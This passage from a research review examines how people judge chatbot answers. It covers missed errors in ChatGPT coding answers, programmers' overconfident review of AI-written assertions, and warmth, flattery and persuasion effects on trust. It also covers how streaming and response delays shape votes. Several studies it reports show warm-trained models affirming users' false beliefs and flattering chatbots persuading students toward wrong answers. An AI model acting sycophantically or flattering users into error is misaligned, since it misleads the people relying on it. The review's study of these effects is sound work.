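ChatGPT was wrong on five of the eight questions, so about 63% of the preferred ChatGPT answers would have been wrong if participants had ignored accuracy. The actual figure was 77%, but participants preferred ChatGPT's answer only about 20 times, so the difference could easily be chance. Still, if participants could reliably spot ChatGPT's errors, the figure should have been well below 63%.

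Participants also saw a good human answer next to the doubtful one, which chatbot users usually don't. Four of the twelve said they compared the two to look for errors. Da Silva and colleagues found that posting on Stack Overflow declined after ChatGPT's release, so programmers with new problems may have fewer human answers to compare with a chatbot's.

Press reports based on the first preprint say that participants preferred ChatGPT 39% of the time, following the 39.34% in the preprint's abstract. In the results section, however, the preference is 34.82%, and 39.34% is the share of incorrect answers that participants failed to identify. The abstract seems to use the second figure in place of the first. The published version gives 35% for the preference and 39% for the incorrect answers missed.

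### Errors that running the code exposes

Kabir and colleagues observed that participants mainly caught obvious errors. They often missed or underestimated errors that could be confirmed only with documentation or a programming environment. Two participants accepted and preferred an answer despite an obvious error. The researchers did not count how often participants caught each type of error, but their labels for the 517 answers suggest which types a quick test would reveal.

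| Code error | Share of code errors | Likely result of running the code |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong syntax | 2% | It doesn't start |
| Wrong or invented function or library | 39% | It usually stops with an error message |
| Incomplete code | 11% | It often stops or does nothing |
| Wrong logic | 48% | It runs, but gives wrong results for some or all inputs |

One of the study's examples shows how wrong logic can pass a test. A beginner's C++ program asked for a position in a list of ten numbers and was supposed to exit if the position was out of range. It crashed instead, because its first check accepted any position that was at least 0 *or* less than 10, which is true of every number. The accepted answer was to change "or" to "and." ChatGPT blamed the second check, which was correct, and changed it to exit only if the position was below 0 *and* at least 10, which is impossible.

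No number meets that condition, so the program would never exit. Someone who tested it with position 3 would see nothing wrong, and would have to enter something like 12 to discover the problem. They could also have found it by reading ChatGPT's explanation, which stated that the new condition "is not possible." Kim and colleagues similarly found that people often accepted answers with self-contradictory explanations.

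Running code would not have exposed many of the errors. Only 28% of the wrong answers had code errors, while 36% had factual errors and 54% had conceptual ones, meaning that ChatGPT had misunderstood the question (an answer could have more than one type of error). For instance, when asked how to use public and private access in C++, ChatGPT instead explained the benefits of encapsulation, the principle behind them. An answer like this may contain no false statements or broken code, so the reader has to notice that it doesn't solve her problem, which is difficult if she doesn't yet understand the problem.

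### Did the writing hide the errors?

In interviews after the task, the researchers asked participants why they had missed errors. Seven of the twelve mentioned ChatGPT's logical, insightful explanations and its comprehensive, easy-to-read solutions. Six mentioned their own lack of expertise. People who rated their knowledge of a topic highly were not clearly better at finding the errors, but the sample could have been too small to show a real difference.

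Participants gave other reasons for their preferences. Ten named correctness, so most were at least trying to choose the accurate answer. Six mentioned language style. Two liked the casual tone of the human answers, and four liked ChatGPT's polite, structured style. One participant said, "It feels like it's trying to teach me something."

These interviews are the only evidence in the study that articulate writing caused people to miss errors. No participant saw the same wrong answers in clumsier prose. ChatGPT's answers also differed from the human ones in content and length, which can affect confidence by itself. Participants correctly identified ChatGPT's answer 81% of the time, so their opinions of AI may have influenced them too. People who have just learned that they missed an error may also not know why they did, and they may say the answer was well explained because that is more comfortable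 than admitting they didn't check it.

### Coding ability since 2023

The 52% error rate is now out of date, and a better model existed even at the time. Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 21 randomly chosen questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly.

Models have improved a lot since. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In March 2025, the figure was about an hour on METR's tasks, which were largely software. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) had reported up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people who attempted METR's coding tasks.

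In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026), researchers had AI agents write their own versions of existing utility programs and fed random input to both sets. The AI versions failed less often than the standard human-written ones. But random testing normally looks for crashes and hangs, so a program could pass while giving wrong results.

If a model makes errors in 52% of its answers and people miss 39% of those errors, about one answer in five misleads its reader. At an error rate of 5%, this falls to one in fifty if people still miss the same share. But the remaining errors may be harder to catch. Coding agents can run their own code and fix whatever fails before anyone sees it, which removes invented functions more easily than misunderstandings. Models also remain weaker at tasks whose success can't be checked automatically. According to Newsroom America's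 *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

### How well programmers judge AI-written code

Kaufman and Murali (2026) ran a larger and better controlled experiment than the Purdue study, reported in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a program behaves as it should. Some researchers hope programmers can review a few AI-written assertions instead of reading all of an AI's code. To test this, Kaufman and Murali asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professionals, to read short functions and judge whether the assertion GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 had written for each one was correct.

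They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they were not simply guessing. But their choices correspond to an AUC of about 0.61, only slightly better than that of the mostly non-expert readers in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 whether they were right or wrong.

In the most lopsided case, a function returned the elements that two lists had in common, each listed once. The incorrect assertion failed only when the first list contained duplicates, and just 10% of the programmers who saw it noticed the error. Across the experiment, programmers took an average of 123 seconds to reject an incorrect assertion and 97 seconds to accept one. More experienced programmers were no more accurate.

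Kaufman and Murali suggest that programmers may be biased towards accepting AI output, or that finding a flaw may be harder than confirming that something works. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because it did not include human-written assertions for comparison.

This study varied the accompanying prose while keeping the code the same, which the Purdue study had not done. Some assertions had no comment, and others had an English comment that was exact, too strict, incomplete or wrong. Comments did not improve accuracy overall, even when they were exact. With an incomplete comment, which left out one of the assertion's conditions, programmers were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% with no comment. Yet their confidence was higher, at 4.25 compared with 3.99. The difference in confidence was statistically significant, but the researchers did not report a significant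 difference in accuracy between incomplete comments and no comment. Accuracy was significantly lower with incomplete comments than with exact ones (p = 0.037, not corrected for multiple comparisons).

This is some evidence that plausible prose can make programmers more confident in their judgment without improving it. But the comments also differed in content, so the result is not only about style. In a follow-up, ten programmers thought aloud as they worked. They usually read the English description first, then checked the code against it. This works well when the description is complete, but if it omits a condition, programmers can easily overlook that condition in the code.

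Comments can also make programmers more willing to use AI code. In *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, Li, Treude and Turel (2025) had 173 programmers attempt a JavaScript problem, then gave them a GPT-4 solution, with or without comments, to help them improve their own. Comments made people's final code more similar to the AI's, regardless of expertise, even though the similarity measure excluded the comments themselves. All the AI's solutions were correct, so following them was reasonable, and the experiment did not test whether comments would also lead people to adopt faulty code.

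Programmers also accept faulty code outside experiments. In *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people about AI-assisted programming, 99% had at some point accepted AI code that later turned out to have a subtle bug. Almost any programmer could probably say the same of colleagues' code, so this tells us little about how often it happens. The differences between respondents are more informative. Those who read code carefully were much less likely to accept it because it "looks right" (a correlation of −0.68) or to check answers less closely when they were presented confidently (−0.62). They also reported fewer bugs in code they had accepted (−0.53). Only 25% of respondents said they thoroughly read every line of code before running it. These are self-reports, and people who consider themselves careful may answer all such questions accordingly.

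Even experts may check closely only after something makes them suspicious. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) describes a study of 22 professional analysts verifying AI-generated data analyses. They first checked what the AI had done, and when something looked wrong, they checked whether the results made sense. If an analysis is polished but wrong, they may not notice anything that prompts this second check.

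Some users rely on another AI model to check an answer. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a study of software engineering students, one participant who was stuck and short of time said that trying a different model was one of their first steps. The models "kept giving similar answers" that did not solve the problem. Models trained on much the same data may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that code works than passing a test the code could have failed.

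## Warmth, humanlike persona and conversation

A chatbot might open its answer with "Great question! I'm so glad you asked. Let's work through it together." The word "I" is humanlike wording, which suggests that someone knowledgeable is behind the text. "So glad" is warmth, which suggests good intentions. "Great question" is flattery, which suggests that the chatbot thinks well of the user. "Let's work through it together" invites a conversation, in which the user can ask for reasons and raise objections. Because these cues usually appear together, a rise in trust could come from any of them.

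Each has some value as a signal between people. For example, someone who means well has less reason to deceive, but can still be wrong about a drug dose.

### Humanlike wording and speech

*Believing Anthropomorphism* (2024) reports an online experiment in which 2,165 US adults used an imitation language model. The researchers varied whether the system called itself "I" or "the system," and whether it answered in text alone or in both text and speech. People who also heard the answers saw the system as more humanlike. *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared four generations using the same cues. The youngest adults, aged 18 to 26, tended to see the system as less humanlike, so results from student samples may not carry over to older users.

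Seeing a chatbot as humanlike is different from trusting it. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly students, chatted with versions of Google's Gemini 2.0. The researchers used prompts to vary the chatbot's warmth and competence for half of the participants, and its cognitive empathy (working out what the user feels) and affective empathy (seeming to share the feeling) for the rest. Each participant rated nine combinations from 1 to 7. The table shows how much ratings rose between the lowest and highest level of each quality.

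| Quality | Humanlike | Trust | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | No significant effect | 2.31 | 3.02 |
| Warmth | 1.31 | 0.60 | 0.53 |
| Cognitive empathy | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.87 |
| Affective empathy | 0.49 | No significant effect | No significant effect |

Warmth made the chatbot seem more human and raised trust in it. Competence raised only trust, and affective empathy made the chatbot seem more human without raising trust. Most of warmth's effect on trust came from the increase from the lowest to the medium level, so a friendly chatbot may gain little trust by becoming effusive.

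A chatbot told to show minimal competence may give plainly poor answers, while one told to show minimal warmth may just be curt, so the results don't establish that competence matters four times as much as warmth. Participants also rated all nine versions one after another, which makes the differences easier to notice than they would be to someone using a single chatbot.

### Warm and neutral chatbots

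*The Decision to Verify* tested whether people act on a warm chatbot's answers, which ratings don't show. The 199 participants were given six hard factual questions, such as when a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. The chatbot answered three correctly. The researchers had the model reword its neutral answers for the warm version, to keep the content the same. The warm answers opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and ended with a friendly offer to explore further. Participants could check the answers anywhere they liked.

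When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of people agreeing with it were about 2.1 times as high for the warm version (p = 0.030). At that ratio, someone who would otherwise accept a wrong answer half the time would accept it about two thirds of the time. When the chatbot was right, the odds were about 1.9 times as high (p = 0.057). These estimates are nearly the same, so warmth may have made people more likely to agree with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong.

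Warmth did not significantly change how often people checked other sources or how accurate their own answers were, though people can reject a wrong answer without finding the right one.

The evidence is weaker than the doubled odds suggest. The analysis adjusted for how difficult people thought each question was for the chatbot, which they reported after answering. If warmth made the chatbot seem more capable, this adjustment would hide part of its effect. "Amazing question!" is also flattery, so the experiment varied flattery as well as warmth. The neutral chatbot was also rated somewhat warm, averaging 4.78 out of 7, compared with 5.66 for the warm one.

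The same researchers got a different result when they asked for a judgment instead of a fact. In *Personalized to Persuade*, Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026) told 407 people in the UK about a fictional city that planned to build a flood barrier. Experts recommended setting money aside for the project's risks, and participants decided whether to approve this budget. An assistant based on GPT-5.4 then gave everyone the same counterarguments. The assistant was either warm or neutral, and for half of the participants it explained the arguments with analogies from their work, studies or hobbies.

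The neutral assistant without personal analogies was the most persuasive, measured by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale. Adding only warmth or only personal analogies reduced this effect by about 7 points, but adding both left it about the same. Yazan and colleagues suggest that a personal reference may seem out of place from an otherwise neutral assistant, though they did not test this.

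None of this clearly changed what people decided. Across the groups, 54% to 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant.

The researchers also tested whether warmth and personal context lead people to follow the assistant by raising their trust in it. They measured competent trust (in the assistant's ability) and emotional trust (how people feel about relying on it). Neither cue significantly changed either kind of trust. Only competent trust predicted following the assistant (p = 0.040), which fits the large effect of competence in the ratings by Kadambi and colleagues. However, people rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because they had just sided with it.

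A warm tone alone therefore seems to have a small and unreliable effect on what people do. The effect could be larger for factual questions, where people often have little other information, than for a budget they can think through. Neither experiment had a truly cold chatbot for comparison.

### Training for warmth and accuracy

These experiments changed the chatbot's tone but kept its content the same. Training a model to be warm may change both. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, which *Nature* published in April 2026, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher tested this on five models: GPT-4o, two sizes of Llama, Mistral-Small and Qwen-32b.

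The researchers started with 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations. They instructed GPT-4o to make each one warmer, with more empathy, informal language and validation, without changing its meaning or facts. They then fine-tuned the five models, training them further to imitate the rewritten replies. Human raters confirmed that the resulting models sounded warmer than the originals.

The researchers tested the original and warm versions of each model on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions. In one example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model replied that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warm model invited the user to explore "this intriguing piece of history together" and wrote that many people believe he escaped.

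The paper's abstract reports an increase in error rates of 10 to 30 percentage points. The average increase on unmodified questions was smaller, at 7.4 points, and ranged from 4.9 points on trivia to 8.6 on medical questions. The gap between warm and original models changed when the researchers added a personal remark or a false belief to the question.

| Form of the question | Extra errors by warm models (percentage points) |
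|---|---|
| Original wording | 7.4 |
| User expresses deference to the model | 5.2 |
| User expresses sadness | 11.9 |
| User states a false belief | 11.0 |
| User states a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

Overall, warm models were about 40% more likely than the original models to affirm users' false beliefs. For example, a user might ask for the capital of France and add that it is probably London. Affirming them is a form of sycophancy, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of accuracy.

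Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a direct, concise and emotionally neutral "cold" style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 13 points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher, and were consistently lower than the warm models'. This comparison rules out fine-tuning in general as the cause of the warm models' extra errors, but it does not show that friendliness itself caused them. The cold examples were also more direct, and directness may make it easier to contradict someone.

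The warm models seemed to keep most of their knowledge and ability. They did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests could miss the increase in errors. The warm models' shorter replies explain little of this increase, since adjusting for length only reduced the average from 7.4 to 7.0 points.

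Instructing a model to be warm, rather than training it to be, had weaker and less consistent effects, but accuracy still fell by up to 14 points when users stated false beliefs.

All five models date from 2024, and companies may use more careful methods to give current models a friendly personality. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training on examples that are both warm and honest, such as a skilled therapist's replies, but don't know whether this would preserve both qualities. The trade-off may arise because people often soften the truth when they are being kind, and models learn from what people write.

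### When warmth affects both errors and trust

Ibrahim and colleagues measured how often models were wrong, but not whether people believed the wrong answers. Their result matters more if warmth also makes people more likely to agree with a model, as it seemed to in *The Decision to Verify*. The table assumes a model that answers 20 of every 100 questions wrongly and users who accept half of those wrong answers. It combines the average increase in errors with the doubled odds of agreement.

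| Model | Wrong answers per 100 | Share of them accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Warm tone, same accuracy | 20 | 67% | 13.4 |
| Trained for warmth, no change in acceptance | 27.4 | 50% | 13.7 |
| Trained for warmth, more acceptance | 27.4 | 67% | 18.4 |

Even if warmth has no effect on users, as the flood-barrier experiment might suggest, the number of accepted errors rises by more than a third. If it does affect them, the number nearly doubles. These figures assume the additional errors are as believable as the existing ones. The additional errors may be more believable when the model agrees with something the user already thinks.

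Among these models, the warmer ones were less accurate. But like fluency, warmth doesn't help someone who uses only one chatbot tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

People who turn to chatbots for comfort may be especially exposed, since they are likely to mention sadness. *Generative Confidants* (Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine, 2026) used diaries, interviews and chat transcripts to study 24 people who used chatbots for emotional support at least weekly. Their trust grew partly from familiarity, as the chatbots' replies became more personal. The researchers think the chatbots' positive, personalised language encouraged this trust and made it harder for people to remember that they were talking to a machine. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot show that the language caused either effect.

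### Conversation compared with a one-line hint

Conversation could protect users by letting them ask questions that expose an error, but it also gives a chatbot more chances to persuade them. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments on this. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. The researchers told the adviser which answer to argue for, whether or not it was right.

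In the experiment that compared conversation with hints, 420 students either chatted with GPT-4.5 or saw one line stating that a certain answer was correct. The last question was always the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence, and both GPT-4.5 and the hint always gave the wrong answer to it. Students switched to that answer 42% of the time after a conversation and 17% of the time after a hint.

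The adviser had been right on all four earlier questions or wrong on all four, and only some students found out which. The table shows how often students switched to the wrong answer on the last question.

| | Conversation | Hint |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback, adviser always right before | 67% | 25% |
| Feedback, adviser always wrong before | 21% | 6% |
| No feedback, adviser always right before | 38% | 19% |
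| No feedback, adviser always wrong before | 48% | 16% |

Students who got feedback became much warier of an adviser that had been wrong. Without feedback, the adviser's record made no significant difference. This matches the experiment by Sah and colleagues, in which people stopped favouring confident advisers only when they could see who had been right.

Unlike the hints, the conversations gave reasons, so the gap between them is not purely an effect of back-and-forth. To isolate that effect, researchers would need to compare a conversation with a single message containing the same arguments. Conversations with more messages were generally no more persuasive, though people who are hard to convince may argue for longer, which could hide a benefit of extra messages.

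Conversation also had a benefit. On the earlier questions, when students without feedback disagreed with the chatbot, they switched to its answer 81% of the time if it was right and 48% if it was wrong. Hints produced no such difference (25% and 32%). It seems harder to argue for a falsehood when the listener can respond.

But this helped mainly people who were already sure of their answer. Combining all four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that true answers were about 17 percentage points more persuasive than false ones to someone who was 90% confident, but only about 1 point more persuasive to someone 50% confident. People usually consult a chatbot about things they are unsure of, so they can expect little protection.

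Reliance can also continue after trust has fallen. In another of the experiments, students received feedback after every question. They rated the reliability of an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row at 2.5 out of 7, but still adopted its answer 61% of the time on a final question they had been unsure about.

### Model and human advisers

Seeming human may not fully explain why people trust chatbots, since a chatbot can win more agreement than a real person. Jones and colleagues paired participants with either GPT-5 or another participant, without saying which. Participants ended up agreeing with the model in 83% of discussions and with the human in 65%. Even in first discussions where the two sides disagreed, the model succeeded 83% of the time, compared with 50% for humans.

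The model's advantage did not depend on passing as a person, because 94% of the people who talked to it recognised it as AI. About half of those who talked to a human also thought they were talking to AI, and this belief made no clear difference to how often they were persuaded.

The model's messages were about four times as long as the humans', and it used mathematics in 59% of its conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Its success is therefore more likely due to detailed explanations than to a humanlike persona. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they didn't understand or believe, so a physics teacher might have done much better.

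### Flattery

Jones and colleagues used a language model to label the strategies in every conversation. When participants initially disagreed with the chatbot, flattery was the strategy most closely associated with persuading them. After accounting for other strategies, the odds of persuading someone were 1.8 times as high when the chatbot flattered them.

The chatbot may have praised people because they were already changing their minds. To reduce this problem, the researchers looked only at the chatbot's first message and adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. The odds were then 2.5 times as high with flattery. This makes a real effect more plausible, but the researchers didn't assign flattery at random, and the labels might have missed signs of willingness in the opening message. Flattery is also not essential,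 since GPT-5 was still highly persuasive on the same questions while flattering people in only 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

Other evidence suggests that flattery can lower trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as what month Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version instructed to agree with whatever they said. Everyone had to use the model for the first question but could skip it after that. In the ordinary ChatGPT group, 47 of 50 people consulted the model and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of 50 in the group with the agreeable version.

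The model in this test agreed with users rather than praising them. A model that repeats your own guess gives you no information, so there is little reason to keep consulting it. The people who followed it were often just keeping their first answer, so even the 29 may not have trusted it. Of the 16 who used it throughout without learning the correct answers, 15 said its responses were neither reliable nor accurate.

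The fall in trust may also come from errors people discovered. Ratings of trust fell significantly among people who learned the correct answers (p = 0.0016), but not among the others (p = 0.26). Carro concludes that agreeing too readily lowers trust whether or not people can verify the answers, but the written comments support this better than the ratings do. Carro also acknowledges that the model's behaviour was extreme, and many participants recognised it as abnormal.

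Sun (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately in an experiment with 224 people. The chatbot was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adapted its position to the user's or kept its own. Adapting its position made the complimentary chatbot seem less authentic and lowered trust in it, but made the neutral chatbot seem more authentic and raised trust.

People may therefore treat praise as a warning when a chatbot also changes its position to agree with them. Without the praise, they may think a good argument persuaded it. This could explain why the blatant agreement in Carro's experiment put people off, while flattery from a chatbot that disagreed with them, as in the conversations studied by Jones and colleagues, did not. It also means that a sycophantic model could earn more trust by continuing to agree without the compliments.

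## Response time, streaming text and displayed reasoning

Users also notice how a chatbot delivers its answer, which can vary while the answer stays the same. The first word may appear after one second or after twenty. Most chatbots then stream the text, showing it piece by piece as the model generates it, but a service that has stored an earlier answer can show it all at once. Some also display the model's "thinking" before the answer.

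A long wait may mean a better answer, because models that reason at length before answering tend to be both slower and more capable. But a busy server also causes delays. A stored answer appears at once because someone asked the same question earlier, though the model may have used just as much computation to produce it.

### Rival predictions

Researchers have proposed several ways in which people might interpret the timing of an answer, and these lead to different predictions.

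| Idea | Same answer shown at once instead of streamed | Streamed answer that takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text matters | No difference | No difference |
| Speed suggests competence | At least as good | Worse |
| Time suggests deliberation | Worse | Better |
| Visible work earns credit | Worse | No difference |

Research on algorithms that make predictions supports the second idea. *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions* (Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans, 2020) reports seven studies with 1,928 people. Participants judged an algorithm's slow predictions to be less accurate than its fast ones, and were less willing to rely on them. The reverse was true for human forecasters. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people see prediction as hard for humans but easy for algorithms, and so think effort improves only the human predictions.

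Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reached the opposite conclusion in *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users' Assessments of the Algorithm's Accuracy*. They were interested in algorithms that help with important decisions, such as whether to grant someone parole. If Efendić and colleagues are right about the reason for their result, slowness might improve people's opinion of an algorithm when the task looks hard for a machine. People may see writing a careful answer as harder for a machine than forecasting a number, so we can't infer from either result how they will interpret a chatbot's pause.

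### The labor illusion

The idea that people value a service more when they can see it working comes from research on websites. Buell and Norton (2011), in *The Labor Illusion*, had 266 people search for a trip on a simulated travel site. Most waited between 10 and 60 seconds. During the wait, some saw a changing list of the sites the service was searching and the fares it had found, while others saw only a progress bar. Everyone got the same flights. People who watched the search rated the service's value at 5.36 out of 7, compared with 4.96 for those who saw only the bar. Longer waits tended to lower the ratings in both groups.

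In another experiment, 118 people tried an instant site and a slow one and chose between them. When the slow site showed the work it was doing, 62% preferred it after a 30-second wait and 63% after a 60-second wait. When it showed only a progress bar, 42% preferred it after 30 seconds and 23% after 60 seconds.

How much people valued the service seems to have depended more on seeing the work than on the amount of work. In a third experiment, some people saw a list of about 100 sites and then waited 30 seconds with only a progress bar. They estimated that the service had searched 53 sites on average, while people who watched the search estimated 28 but valued the service more (5.13 compared with 4.49). In a fourth experiment, raising the number of sites from 3 to 36 had no significant effect on value.

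Showing the work lowered ratings when the result was poor. On a simulated dating site, people who watched a 15-second search and got a match with an unattractive photo rated the service at 2.47, compared with 3.24 for people who got such a match instantly. People can tell at once that they don't like a photo, but a chatbot's wrong answer often looks as good as a right one, so showing the work could make a wrong answer more appealing.

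These experiments measured how much people valued a service, including what they would pay for it, not whether they believed its results. Streaming also differs from the displays in these experiments because users watch the answer itself appear.

### The wait before the first word

Tan and colleagues tested waits of 2, 9 and 20 seconds before the first word of an answer. Their results fit the idea that a pause suggests thought, though answers seemed barely more thoughtful after 20 seconds than after 9. On a 7-point scale, people rated thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. They rated usefulness at 6.19 after 2 seconds and 6.44 after 9, while usefulness ratings after 20 seconds did not differ significantly from either.

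Delay had no significant effect on trust. Average ratings of the statement "I trust the information provided by the AI assistant" were between 5.80 and 6.19 in every group. Each delay had only about 80 participants, so the experiment could have missed a small effect. Still, people can evidently find an answer more thoughtful without trusting it much more.

Many people did not notice the wait. About 27% of those who waited 2 seconds said they had noticed a delay, compared with 66% at 9 seconds and 82% at 20. Of the 140 people who noticed one, about 45% felt it made little or no difference, and 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking or processing. Another 14% suspected a technical problem, especially after the longest waits. One participant said the delay "made me question if my internet cut off."

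The screen showed only a pulsing cursor during the wait. Commercial chatbots often explain the pause, which could change how people interpret it. Tan and colleagues cite research in which a message such as "Analyzing your request..." made a system seem more transparent and raised trust.

### A lottery between streamed and stored answers

In *Worth the Wait?*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) studied what happens without any streaming, using data from compar:IA, a chatbot arena run by the French Ministry of Culture. The arena's designers had expected that visitors might see faster answers as more fluent or reliable.

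In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to save money. When a visitor entered a prompt that a model had recently answered, the platform randomly either streamed a fresh answer from that model or replayed one of the model's stored answers to the same prompt. It randomized separately for each of the two models.

The software was supposed to release a replay in about fifteen pieces, with short pauses, to make it look like streaming. A flaw in the server code cut the pauses short, which accidentally created a randomised experiment on instant display. Half of the replays finished within 0.3 seconds, while the median fresh answer to the same set of prompts took 4.3 seconds.

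The public data do not show which answers were eligible for a replay, so Chen and colleagues worked this out from the conversation logs. They found 11,699 eligible answers, of which 65% were replays. For the same model and prompt, replays and fresh answers went to similar visitors and were almost equally long, as expected if replays were assigned at random.

Replays won only 22% of the 474 votes that picked a winner between a replay and a fresh answer. Among answers to the same prompt, being a replay lowered the chance of winning such a vote by 25.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 17 to 34). For comparison, an answer about 2.7 times as long as its rival won about 14 points more often on the same site.

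Chen and colleagues also checked whether the replayed texts happened to be worse, using 265 stored texts that had received decisive votes both when streamed and when replayed. On average, the same text won 57% of these votes when it was streamed and 29% when it appeared all at once. This comparison is not randomised, since the streamed version always came first, but it gives almost the same result as the lottery. Outdated answers don't explain the penalty either, since it was still 24.7 points when prompts about dates or current events were excluded.

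Voters could also attach labels to the answers. The table shows how much more or less often, in percentage points, they gave each label to an answer that appeared at once than to the answer beside it.

| Label | Replay compared with fresh answer to the same prompt | Same text, replayed compared with streamed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | −21.0 | −23.2 |
| Superficial | +12.7 | +12.2 |
| Incorrect | +8.0 | +7.0 |

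The last row comes closest to showing that delivery changes whether people believe an answer. But the labels were optional, and voters chose them when they voted. Someone who disliked an abrupt answer might have labeled it incorrect to justify rejecting it, without doubting any particular claim.

The headline figure also leaves out ties, which were common. If a tie counts as half a win, the penalty falls to 15.9 points. More than 60% of the conversations ended without a vote, and replays did not change that share.

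The prompts were also unusual, because the lottery could include only those that people had entered more than once. The ten most frequent accounted for 62% of eligible answers, and many were short questions, such as what the capital of France is. If both models get an easy question right, voters have little to compare except delivery. But the penalty also appeared with long answers. It was 19 points when the two answers averaged under 300 characters and 48 points when they averaged over 1,500, though these estimates are too imprecise to show that it grows with length.

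Part of the penalty came from the contrast with an answer that was still being written. Visitors could give answers a thumbs-up, and did so for 5.6% of answers when both were fresh. For a replay, the rate was 3.0 percentage points lower beside a fresh answer and 1.4 points lower beside another replay. So instant display made an answer less popular even when the other answer also appeared instantly. People using an ordinary chatbot see no second answer, so they might react less strongly than the votes suggest.

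### Slower streaming

The lottery compares streaming with no streaming. To find out whether slower streaming earns extra credit, Chen and colleagues analysed 324,029 compar:IA conversations in which both answers were fresh. Long answers take longer to write, and some models are slower than others, so the researchers measured how long each answer took relative to what they would expect:

slowness = log(actual time) − log(expected time)

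The expected time depends on the model, the month, and the length of the answer and its reasoning. A slowness of 0.7 means the answer took about twice as long as expected.

An answer's content could still make it slow, so the researchers also made estimates using only the slowness they could predict from the same model's answers to other visitors that day. When a provider is busy, everyone's answers slow down, whatever they asked.

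Taking twice as long changed an answer's chance of winning by an estimated −2 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −5.4 to +1.4. Slower streaming therefore had no detectable benefit, and a large one is unlikely.

Longer waits made visitors less likely to ask a second question. About 23% asked one, and doubling the wait lowered this share by about 1.3 percentage points. Most of the drop came from the slowest fifth of conversations. In the slowest tenth, where the median wait was 111 seconds, visitors were 3.6 points less likely to continue than in the fastest tenth.

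The researchers found a similar pattern in 4.4 million ChatGPT replies from WildChat, a collection of everyday conversations. Slower replies made users less likely to send another message. But when they looked only at delays caused by congestion, the effect came mainly from the old GPT-3.5 models, with no clear effect for GPT-4-class models.

Someone may stop asking questions because she has what she needed or has run out of patience, rather than because she distrusts the answer. But follow-up questions can reveal errors, so a long wait that discourages them could leave some errors unnoticed even if it doesn't affect trust.

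### Reconciling the results

Tan and colleagues found that answers seemed more thoughtful when the first word appeared later, but Chen and colleagues found no benefit from slower answers. Both results can be right because the studies changed different parts of the wait.

| Comparison | Start of the answer | Rest of the answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | After 2, 9 or 20 seconds | Always 25 tokens per second | Answers after 2 seconds seemed less thoughtful |
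| Chen and colleagues, replays | Together with the other answer | Almost all at once | Replays lost votes |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | Together with the other answer | Longer total time | No detectable change in votes, fewer follow-up questions |

At 25 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes 20 seconds to appear. Nobody in that experiment therefore saw a full answer appear at once, not even the people who waited only 2 seconds for the first word.

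On compar:IA, neither answer appears until both models have begun to respond. If one model is slow to start, visitors wait for both, so the delay can't easily make that model seem more thoughtful than the other. A benefit like the one Tan and colleagues found could therefore exist without affecting the votes.

The lottery results count against two of the predictions. If only the text mattered, replays should have done as well as streamed answers, and if people took speed as a sign of competence, replays should have done at least as well. Streaming helped but slower streaming added nothing, as one would expect if people give credit for visible work. In the labor illusion experiments, people also gave higher ratings for visible work but not for longer waits.

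But the data do not show that voters were thinking about effort. Text that appears at a comfortable pace may be easier to read, while people tend to skim a block that appears all at once. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment with AI writing tools in which people rated texts highest when the words appeared slightly faster than average reading speed, although the effect was small. In another study they cite, people accepted answers more readily when the text appeared word by word than line by line, because they felt more immersed. An instant answer may also look like a stock reply.

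It is also unclear why slower streaming showed no effect. Some voters may have taken the extra time as a sign of care while others found it annoying, and the two reactions could have cancelled out.
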